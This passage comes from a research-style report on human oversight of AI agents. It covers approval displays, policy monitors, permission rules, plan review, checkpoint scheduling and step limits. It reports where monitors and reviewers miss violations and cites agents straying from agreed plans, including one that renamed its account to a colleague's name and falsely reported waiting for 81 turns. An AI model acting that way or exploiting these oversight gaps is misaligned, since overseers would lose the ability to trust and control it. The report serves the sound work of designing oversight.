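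The fuller displays also led people to refuse harmless requests more often. Participants refused 8.3% of them with the short description and 14.2% with the ledger. At the ledger's rate, the invoice firm's reviewer would stop about 140 of the 1,000 acceptable calls each month. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests in the study were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

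The same suspicion probably raised the catch rates. Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when harmful requests are rare, but they did not test whether people still read the ledger after approving hundreds of harmless actions.

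Participants were also judging someone else's task. A bookkeeper who wrote "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it, and quoting it would then help less than it did in the study. The reminder could matter more on a task lasting several days.

The extra reading time is easier to justify for a few important actions than for every call. At 33.2 seconds each, reviewing all 1,010 of the invoice firm's monthly calls would take more than nine hours, while reviewing only the 60 emails and deletions would take 33 minutes.

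### Where the ledger fell short

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. If the agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a report and attaches the report to an email, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows omits the steps in between. The reviewer has to trust the statement or go back to the log. A small diagram of the steps might help, but nobody has tested one in this setting. With only 30 decisions per display, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the ledger.

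The other weakness is the software that writes the statement. Every statement in the user study was correct, but a real product needs a monitor to work out the consequences. The researchers' monitor records each tool call and tracks which files came from which. When the agent creates a file, the monitor treats everything the agent read to make it as a source, whether or not any text was copied. This avoids losing track of sensitive data, but it isn't enough to settle the invoice case, because a proper summary also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check how the agent made the file.

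In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the researchers removed part of the record of the agent's actions, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. This is a serious limitation because an agent that uses several companies' tools may leave no complete record anywhere.

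The monitor's errors add to the reviewer's. In the user study, people with correct statements still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations. If the monitor supplied correct statements for 69 of every 80 violations and people stopped those at the same rate as in the study, they would stop a little over 60% of all violations, plus any they worked out from the log themselves. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different cases.

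A wrong statement might do more harm than a missing one, because a confident summary gives the reviewer a reason not to look at the evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people notice deliberate errors in summaries.

The monitor worked well when it blocked actions without asking anyone. Across 120 runs per model, it reduced the number with harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one small model working as an agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. With the monitor, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. For violations that the monitor can recognise, also asking a person may therefore add little except a chance that the person approves them by mistake.

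A person can help more when the monitor can't determine whether to block an action. In these tests, the monitor blocked such actions too, and agents completed only 76.7% of harmless runs when part of the record was missing. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. The bookkeeper might then learn that the monitor has no record of how the agent made report.csv, which is a good reason to open the file before sending it.

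## Can rules or an approved plan replace repeated prompts?

Standing rules and plan approval let a person make some decisions before the agent starts, so fewer prompts interrupt the run. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but stopped less overreach.

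### How a rule reaches an action

A rule such as "never delete anything" has to apply to tools whose names the user has never seen. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and matches them to the user's rules:

1. When the agent connects to a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs. It labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending money, sending information, deleting something or reading private data. One tool can have several labels.
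2. When the agent calls the tool, the program looks up the user's rule for each label, which is allow, ask or never.
3. If the rules conflict, the strictest one wins, as in Claude Code.
4. If no rule applies, or the model was unsure of the label, the program asks the user.

Suppose the bookkeeper from the invoice example lets the agent read private data, requires it to ask before sending anything, and forbids deletion. A tool that emails bank statements both reads private data and sends it, so the agent has to ask before using it. A tool that merges two files and deletes the originals is forbidden, even though merging alone would be allowed.

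The labels describe what a tool can do, not what it does in a particular call. This is enough for a tool that only sends email, but a tool that runs scripts might delete files, send data or add up numbers. The bookkeeper's rule therefore blocks either every script or none, depending on whether the model labels the tool as a deletion tool.

The labelling is also unreliable. Yan tested it on 100 new tools that three people had labelled independently. The model's main label matched theirs for 90% of the tools, but its complete set of labels matched for only 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11%, but raised unnecessary stops to 7%.

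Asking didn't help more because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of 120 tools. Yet when Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five got different action labels in different runs. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate on everyday tools may be lower. The rate could also be much higher if somebody writes a misleading description on purpose, which Yan did not test. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A firm whose agent has only a few tools can avoid most of the problem by having a person check the labels once.

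### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan checked the experiment's labels by hand, so labelling errors did not affect the results. In August 2026, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

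Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model reviewed the actions and passed ten of them to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
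|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model review with escalation | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all required actions.

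The rules didn't reliably save time either. The rules group was about 13 seconds faster than the group that approved everything, but the interval runs from 46 seconds faster to 21 seconds slower. The rules group's time includes setting the rules, which seems to have taken about half a minute and would not need repeating the next day. Rules could therefore save time over weeks of use.

Most of the drop in prompts, though, came from five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox and adding the trip to the calendar, which fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for everyone in the rules group. The participants' own rules removed only about two more prompts per person. A designer could get most of the reduction by not asking about searches and calendar entries.

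### Why "ask" gave so little protection

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a prompt appears.

The rules group faced 245 cases of overreach in total, seven for each person:

| Rule | Cases of overreach | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
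| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

So of the 148 that ran, users had approved 133. Careless "allow" rules account for only 15.

More puzzlingly, the rules group was more willing to approve the same actions. They approved 67% of the prompts they saw about overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. They let the assistant read private messages in 17 of 23 cases, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group. Part of this is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for private data didn't see those prompts and were probably the most likely to refuse them. But selection can't explain the 20-point gap in overreach blocked, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

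Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The study can't confirm this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control. People also often didn't follow their earlier intentions. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle several of these actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" but later got a prompt about that action, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

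Yan first assigned participants to the groups at random, but the rules group ended up smaller than the others, so Yan recruited more people into that group alone. These later recruits might differ from the other participants, which could also explain the gap. Yan therefore repeated the analysis on the 94 people originally assigned at random, 16 of whom had set rules. The gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2. This suggests that the later recruitment doesn't explain the result, although 16 people is a small group.

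Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts any action the user had not asked for as overreach, even if the user then agreed to it. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may just want it, and everyone in the rules group who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Approving the permanent deletion of a work record, as 17 of 29 people did, is harder to defend. But no real records or money were at stake, so people may have approved actions more readily than they would outside the study.

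The categories were broad, which gave people a good reason to avoid "never". A ban on spending would have stopped the $35 ride as well as the $25 airport lounge pass. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions along with the 31 cases of overreach. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even for private information, which the day's tasks never required, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

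Yan suggests narrower rules, which nobody has tested in this setting. The bookkeeper could allow email to the finance director, require a prompt for any other address, and forbid deletion. Yan also proposes that before users choose an "ask" rule, they see how often it would interrupt them.

A stricter approach is to block some actions without giving the user a chance to approve them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally. The software still applies the user's own standing rules in this mode, before the permission classifier evaluates the action, but it ignores any "allow" rule so broad that it would permit almost any code.

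### What a 39% rejection rate means

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

Part of the gap probably comes from the number of decisions in a plan. If a person objected to each decision 3% of the time, independently, they would object to at least one decision in a 16-decision plan about 39% of the time, without reviewing any of them more carefully. People may also reject a plan to ask for a better version.

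Many objections to plans are about the approach rather than safety. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about failed delegation, one user describes spending a long time on a plan that kept proposing unnecessary components, such as a new email service when one already existed. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who reviews plans before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work" and uses up a lot of tokens. Rejecting a wasteful plan is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the same person would notice a dangerous step.

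People also change plans when nothing in them is dangerous. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people made spreadsheets with an agent for tasks such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film. Ten of them (42%) changed the first plan. With so few people, the closeness to 39% may be a coincidence, but the study shows that ordinary preferences can produce a similar rate.

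Closer reading could still be part of the explanation, because people seem to review some types of task more carefully than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers might well read a plan carefully and then approve the prompts that follow without reading them closely.

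*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch bad plans by showing 248 participants plans with known flaws, which an agent based on GPT-3.5 would carry out. One task was to make two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 80% and 89% of participants trusted it to produce the correct outcome, but it failed every time. Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate only to between 10% and 13%.

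That flaw was a technical quirk that participants knew about only from a short tutorial, so people might be better at spotting a plan to delete the wrong folder. In three other tasks, the plan was already correct, and participants' edits made it worse on average. The model is several generations old, and current agents make fewer such mistakes, but people have not necessarily become better at spotting them.

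Asking people to name an assumption behind a plan may help them review it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which some of the AI's plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Some participants had to name an assumption behind one step before giving their final judgement. This reduced overreliance on flawed output more than asking what would happen if a key step changed, and it did not make the task feel more demanding, but participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Participants saw each plan together with a finished draft, so the result may not carry over fully to approving a plan before any work exists.

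The invoice agent's "remove duplicates" step works only if two invoices that look alike are for the same bill. A bookkeeper who has to write down that assumption is more likely to remember the supplier who charges the same amount twice a month.

### Planning together

Some systems let the user write the plan with the agent instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists its intended steps, which the user can edit, reorder or ask it to rewrite. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. If it later proposes a new plan, the user must approve that too.

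Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly with help from a second model that played the user and had access to a human-written solution plan, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no such plan but was a stronger model than the agent. Better planning can't explain all of the improvement, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck. The simulated user with the plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

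When 12 people tried Magentic-UI, they mostly edited plans to reflect their preferences. Several found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't incorporate their changes. Some also found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change.

Kumar and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of planning better, because each person used the same spreadsheet agent with and without planning. Planning lengthened the average task from 8.8 to 10.4 minutes, but reduced the text the model generated from about 17,000 to 11,000 tokens, because people asked for fewer corrections afterwards. The finished spreadsheets did not differ notably. Most of the benefit came from the agent's questions rather than from people reading the plan. In an average session, participants stated about four requirements in reply to the agent's questions and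 fewer than one after seeing the plan. An agent that asks two or three good questions might provide much of the benefit without a formal plan.

At first, a single agent in the prototype handled both planning and action, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. To make sure that planning came before action, the researchers gave planning to a separate agent with no editing tools.

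Cocoa, a system for researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), lets people alternate between planning and carrying out the plan, so they can revise it when the agent finds something unexpected, such as the two similar invoices. The user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves, and the agent pauses when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can also run one step at a time, correct its result and change the rest of the plan. The bookkeeper could let the agent match invoices with payments but keep the decision about duplicates.

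In a study with 16 researchers, participants found Cocoa easier to steer than an ordinary chat with the same agent, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. They rated the two about equally for usefulness and ease of use. They edited about a third of the steps. In the laboratory, they gave most steps to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially those that required judgement. Neither study measured whether people caught more errors this way.

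### What a plan leaves out

A plan is readable because it leaves out details. Kumar and colleagues limited theirs to seven one-sentence steps and told the agent to omit technical details. A user could reasonably approve the step "Email the unpaid total to the finance director", but the plan would not reveal that the agent will later get the total wrong or pick an old address.

In one of He and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to arrange a trip to Japan. Its plan was correct, but while carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it ran unattended with the original plan, and 23% of the time when people could check and correct each step. Newer models would probably choose better, but a person approving the plan still couldn't see a bad choice that comes later.

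Agents also depart from plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 11.5% of the reports were about an agent leaving the expected course, such as an agreed plan, while 1.8% were about a bad plan. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents stray.

An accepted plan can make such a departure harder to notice. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done and judged the work by it because that was easier than reviewing the code. If the bookkeeper's agent deletes an invoice that the plan never mentioned, the bookkeeper won't learn of it by rereading the plan. A standing rule against deletion might have prevented it.

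## How often should a person check progress on a long task?

Someone who checks an agent's work after every step finds each mistake right away but may spend longer checking than the agent spends working. Checking only at the end means one interruption, but an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it. When the steps are alike and mistakes are easy to see and repair, the fastest schedule is in between, perhaps every 9 steps for an agent that gets 3% of steps wrong and every 30 for one that gets 0.3% wrong. Whatever the schedule, an action that nobody can undo needs a check just before it.

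### How errors compound

If an agent has the same probability of doing each step correctly, and its errors are independent, its probability of finishing without an error is that per-step probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | No error in 10 steps | In 30 steps | In 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

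Errors in real runs are not independent, so agents can do worse or better than this calculation predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the calculation "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), however, the average success rate of ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long. If errors were independent, it would have fallen to roughly 34%.

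### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people looked at the final screen to confirm that the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one, explained the mistake to the agent, and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone.

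The later the check, the more steps there are to search and redo. The researchers turned this into a formula for the expected time. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check it after step j:

T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + f(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum Σ covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error might be. The symbols mean:

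- T(i, j): the expected time from step i to the end of the task, if the next check comes after step j.
- c(j): the time to confirm the work after step j.
- P(i, j): the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, which is the product of their individual success rates.
- V(j): the expected time from step j onwards if all later checks come at the best points. After the last step it is zero.
- F(i, m): the probability that step m is the first wrong one, so that the steps between i and m succeed and m fails.
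- D(i, m): the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one.
- f(m): the time to explain the correction.
- R(m, j): the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(m − 1): the expected time from step m − 1, the last step known to be correct. It appears because the redone steps may contain new errors and need checking too.

The best next check is the j that minimizes T(i, j), and V(i) is that minimum. Since each V depends on later ones, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. The formula leaves out the time to explain a correction, because every error needs explaining whenever the person finds it. It also leaves out the first run of each step, which takes equally long on any schedule.

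### A five-step example

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the agent's five steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, and so does inspecting or redoing one step.

Once a person has confirmed step 4, the only check left is after step 5, and it takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong. If it is, inspecting it takes one unit, redoing it takes another, and the person then has to check step 5 again. The expected number of units remaining is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives 1.53.

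A person who has confirmed step 3 has a choice. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while waiting until step 5 takes 2.39, so waiting is better. Continuing back to the start gives this schedule:

| Last confirmed step | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
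| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The person should check after step 2, once the two least reliable steps are over, and then at the end. If the first check shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3 instead of at the end. Checking every step would take 9.0 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

### A rule of thumb for equal steps

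If all steps are alike and errors are rare, a simple approximation can replace the backward calculation. Suppose a person checks every k steps, and let c be the time to confirm, q the error rate per step, and s the time to diagnose and redo one step.

Confirming takes c per interval, or c/k per step. About kq of the intervals contain an error. On average the error is halfway through, so the person inspects about k/2 steps and the agent redoes about k/2, which together take ks/2. The expected repair time is therefore kq × ks/2 per interval, or qks/2 per step. The total, c/k + qks/2, is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens when

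k ≈ √(2c/(qs))

For c = 20 seconds and s = 15 seconds, this gives an interval of about 9 steps at an error rate of 3% and about 30 steps at 0.3%. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore makes the interval only about three times as long.

Suppose a 30-step task has a 3% error rate, and the 15 seconds consist of 5 to inspect a step and 10 to redo it. Checking every ten steps would take about two and a half minutes, including confirmations and repairs. Checking only at the end would take about four minutes, and checking every step would take more than ten minutes.

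Nobody knows q exactly, but a rough guess is good enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the expected time for confirming and repairs by only 25%. A person can also adjust the interval without estimating q. Expected confirming time and repair time are equal at the best interval, so someone who spends much more time confirming than repairing should check less often. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes the same balance for long computer jobs, which save their state at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy everything. The square-root rule for those jobs dates from 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

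*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations. A program checked the calculations perfectly, and after an error the model repeated the whole interval instead of restarting from the wrong step. Each error therefore creates more work, so the factor of 2 disappears from the formula and the best interval is shorter. For three different amounts of work per check, the theory correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would require the least total work: 4, 8 and 16 steps.

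Only the fixed part of the time to confirm, c, belongs in the formula, such as the time to stop other work and remember what the task was. If a person has to read every step since the last check, the reading time grows with k, and checking less often doesn't save any of it. The fixed part also includes any time the agent sits idle until somebody notices that it is waiting. If that adds ten minutes to each check, the interval at a 3% error rate grows from 9 steps to about 50, so a 30-step task would need only the final check.

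### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They simulated the agent by showing participants prepared screenshots after a realistic wait, with the agent's speed fixed for each task. The 48 participants, from a university community, did each of three tasks both ways. The content differed between the two versions, but both had an error planted in the same place and modelled on a real agent's failure. Each participant also did one run without an error, so that they would not expect one every time.

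| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Cooking in the video game *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). People spent more time confirming, but 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference.

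The benefit depended on where the error was. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. When a run has no error, checks can only add time. Each of the compared runs contained an error, but at the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would have none, so the average saving over all runs would probably be smaller than 13.54%.

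Nobody in the experiment checked every step or followed a simple rule such as checking every four steps, so the participants may have liked having some checks along the way without needing this particular schedule. The researchers compared other frequencies in a simulation, with checks placed at random. Very few checks and very many were slow, and the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so this result confirms the arithmetic more than it shows how real people would perform.

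### Early, late or evenly spaced checks

The rule of thumb spaces checks evenly because it treats all steps alike. Some evidence suggests that the first check should come sooner. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through failed runs by teams of agents. In 88 of these runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and typically took another two thirds of the run to show in the result. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model did the tracing, and its answer was within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs.

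Reviewing can also become slower as the work grows. Luo and Ding (2026) proved in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that, under their assumptions, this makes it best to start with short gaps between reviews and never shorten them later. If a late review takes no longer than an early one, nearly equal gaps are best. They tested this on ten web pages that an agent built in ten stages, with three reviews each. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.7 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.6 for stages 2, 5 and 8, and 6.6 for stages 7, 8 and 9. With only ten pages, the difference between the first two scores is too small to mean much, but reviewers on the earliest schedule also had less material to cover. Language models played the reviewers and the judge, so the test is weak evidence about human attention.

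The time between checks can also depend on what each check finds. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a second model to check a coding agent at fixed intervals and give it advice. Of 155 tasks that the agent had failed on its own, it solved 24% with advice every 3 steps and 14% with advice every 15. On the 145 tasks it could already solve, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and the frequent checks mostly used up tokens. The researchers therefore built a monitor that waits longer after a satisfactory check and returns to the short interval after a serious problem. The monitor was a newer model than the agent, so some of the benefit came from its advice, not just the timing. A person could easily follow the same pattern. The bookkeeper could check the first few invoices an agent matches, then every tenth, and go back to every few if one is wrong.

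### If the check misses the error

The scheduling formula assumes that people recognize a wrong step when they inspect it. In five of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, people failed to identify an error. In three of those trials, people playing *Overcooked* noticed that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to fix it later. Another common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screen. The list might show that the agent had clicked on 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who read only the list would approve the wrong date.

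Frequent checks help even if they miss some errors. Suppose a person inspects each of 30 steps, never rejects a good one, and catches 70% of the bad ones. By a formula from Zhao and colleagues, a 3% error rate per step falls to about 0.9%, and the chance of a correct result rises from 40% to about 76%. But this assumes that the person is as attentive at step 30 as at step 1. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply that every check draws on, and finds that more checks can then make the work less safe. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 prompts, which gives this model some support.

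A missed error also undermines the next diagnosis. Once a person has confirmed step 10, every step up to that point counts as correct under the formula, and the person will assume the same. If step 7 was wrong, a search that starts at step 11 can't find the cause.

Checking sooner doesn't help with errors that become visible only later. For computer jobs, Saxena and colleagues found that when errors take a long time to show, the best interval is at least as long as that delay. If an agent skips a page of the bank statement, for example, each match it makes may look right, and the gap appears only when somebody compares the total with the bank's. Checking at that point is therefore more useful than checking several times before it.

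Redoing the work may not fix the problem either. The formula assumes that a corrected agent has its usual chance of success. Returning the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A person checking progress therefore needs to look for the belief behind a mistake as well as the mistake itself. The record often helps, since 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, though the agents mostly ignored that evidence.

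### When time is not the only cost

The formula counts only the time it takes to redo a mistake, even if the mistake is a wrong flight booking, and it treats a minute of a person's attention the same as a minute of waiting for the agent. Waiting matters less if the person can do other work while the agent redoes its steps. In the earlier example, leaving out the 10 seconds of redoing lengthens the best interval from 9 steps to 16 at a 3% error rate.

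Irreversible harm changes the answer more. Suppose the invoice agent emails a wrong total at step 20 and the next check comes after step 27. The check can reveal the error, but the email has already been sent. Adding a check just before the email is more efficient than checking more often throughout the run, because even a check every nine steps has only a one-in-nine chance of falling at that point. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The check should cover both the email and the work that led to it, because even at an error rate of 0.3% per step, there is about a 6% chance that something has gone wrong in the first 20 steps.

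People can't always tell in advance which steps will be hard to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A progress check or a step limit would have ended the wait. But restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account name, because that change was outside the agent's memory. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to recover from 129 recorded errors, makes the related point that an agent may be able to fix an error and still be unable to complete the task.

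### More reliable agents

Zhou and colleagues chose their accuracies of 87.5% to 93% per step to match agents that completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents in late 2026 are often far more reliable. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, with each problem depending on the previous answer. When it worked through each chain in one go, it solved every problem in 64 of the 70 chains, which implies an error rate of about 0.6% per problem. With the same 20 and 15 seconds as before, the rule of thumb gives an interval of a little over 20 steps, so a 16-step task would need only a check at the end.

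The same model made errors in 4.9% of steps when it had to calculate with 16-digit numbers, which would shorten the interval to about seven steps. The error rate used to set the interval therefore has to come from similar work, and it may be hard to get for the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure. On open-ended work, errors per step may be the wrong thing to count. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. A report can fall short of that standard even if no one would mark any single step as wrong.

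People also give better agents longer tasks. An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step has a 97% chance of completing 30 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. For the longer task, the rule gives a check about every 52 steps, or 19 in all. About 5% of those checks would find an error, compared with about 24% for an agent that gets 3% of its steps wrong and is checked every nine steps. As agents improve, a larger share of checks find nothing, which makes it harder for the person to keep checking carefully.

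## What do limits on steps, time and spending achieve?

A limit on steps, time or spending can end a run that nobody is checking. It limits how long a stuck agent can keep going and how much it can waste, but not how much damage each action does. If the limit is too low, it also ends runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that 112 runs in one set of coding experiments hit a limit of 60 turns, and that 108 of them completed successfully when repeated with a limit of 120.

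### What the scaffold counts

The scaffold keeps a running count and compares it with the limit before calling the model again. Once the count reaches the limit, the scaffold makes no more calls, whatever the model wants to do next. The scaffold can count several things:

| Limit on | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | An agent that keeps repeating itself | A few very expensive steps |
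| Tokens | Long outputs and a growing history | Charges from tools, such as paid searches |
| Money | Spending from any source the scaffold can price | Costs that the scaffold learns about too late |
| Time | A command that never finishes | Several agents spending quickly in parallel |
| Risky writes | Repeated emails, payments or deletions | The first one |

A time limit needs a separate timer. If the scaffold checks the time only between steps, it can't stop a command that hangs.

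Many scaffolds combine limits. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents compete, each agent had 30 steps and $1 per round, and every tool result showed how much of each the agent had used. The agents almost never reached the spending limit, but some models often ran out of steps.

A video agent described below has a limit of 125 "steps", but its scaffold counts about three for each tool call, so the limit allows only about 42 calls.

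### Why 50 steps can cost $4 or $38

Because the scaffold resends the whole history at every step, later steps cost more than earlier ones. If the run starts with b tokens of instructions and each step adds a tokens to the history, the model reads this many tokens in n steps:

nb + a × n(n − 1)/2

Two runs that stop at the same 50-step limit can differ in cost by a factor of more than eight. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1.475 million tokens in total, which would cost about $4.40 at $3 per million. If the agent opens long files and each step adds 10,000 tokens, the total is 12.5 million tokens, which would cost $37.50.

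Doubling the number of steps also more than doubles the number of tokens used. In the cheaper run, the first 25 steps use 425,000 tokens, and all 50 use about three and a half times as many.

Providers reduce this effect by charging less for text the model has recently read, often about a tenth of the normal price. Even so, *TraceLab* (2026) found that rereading the history made up 59.5% of the cost of coding agents. *TurnCost* (2026) found that cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. Its data left out runs that hit a limit, so the longest runs are missing.

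### Loops that no limit covers

A step limit works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without any effective limit. They reviewed the scan's 74 alerts by hand and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned.

One of the loops was in a project called bisheng, in code that lets a model search the web:

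1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
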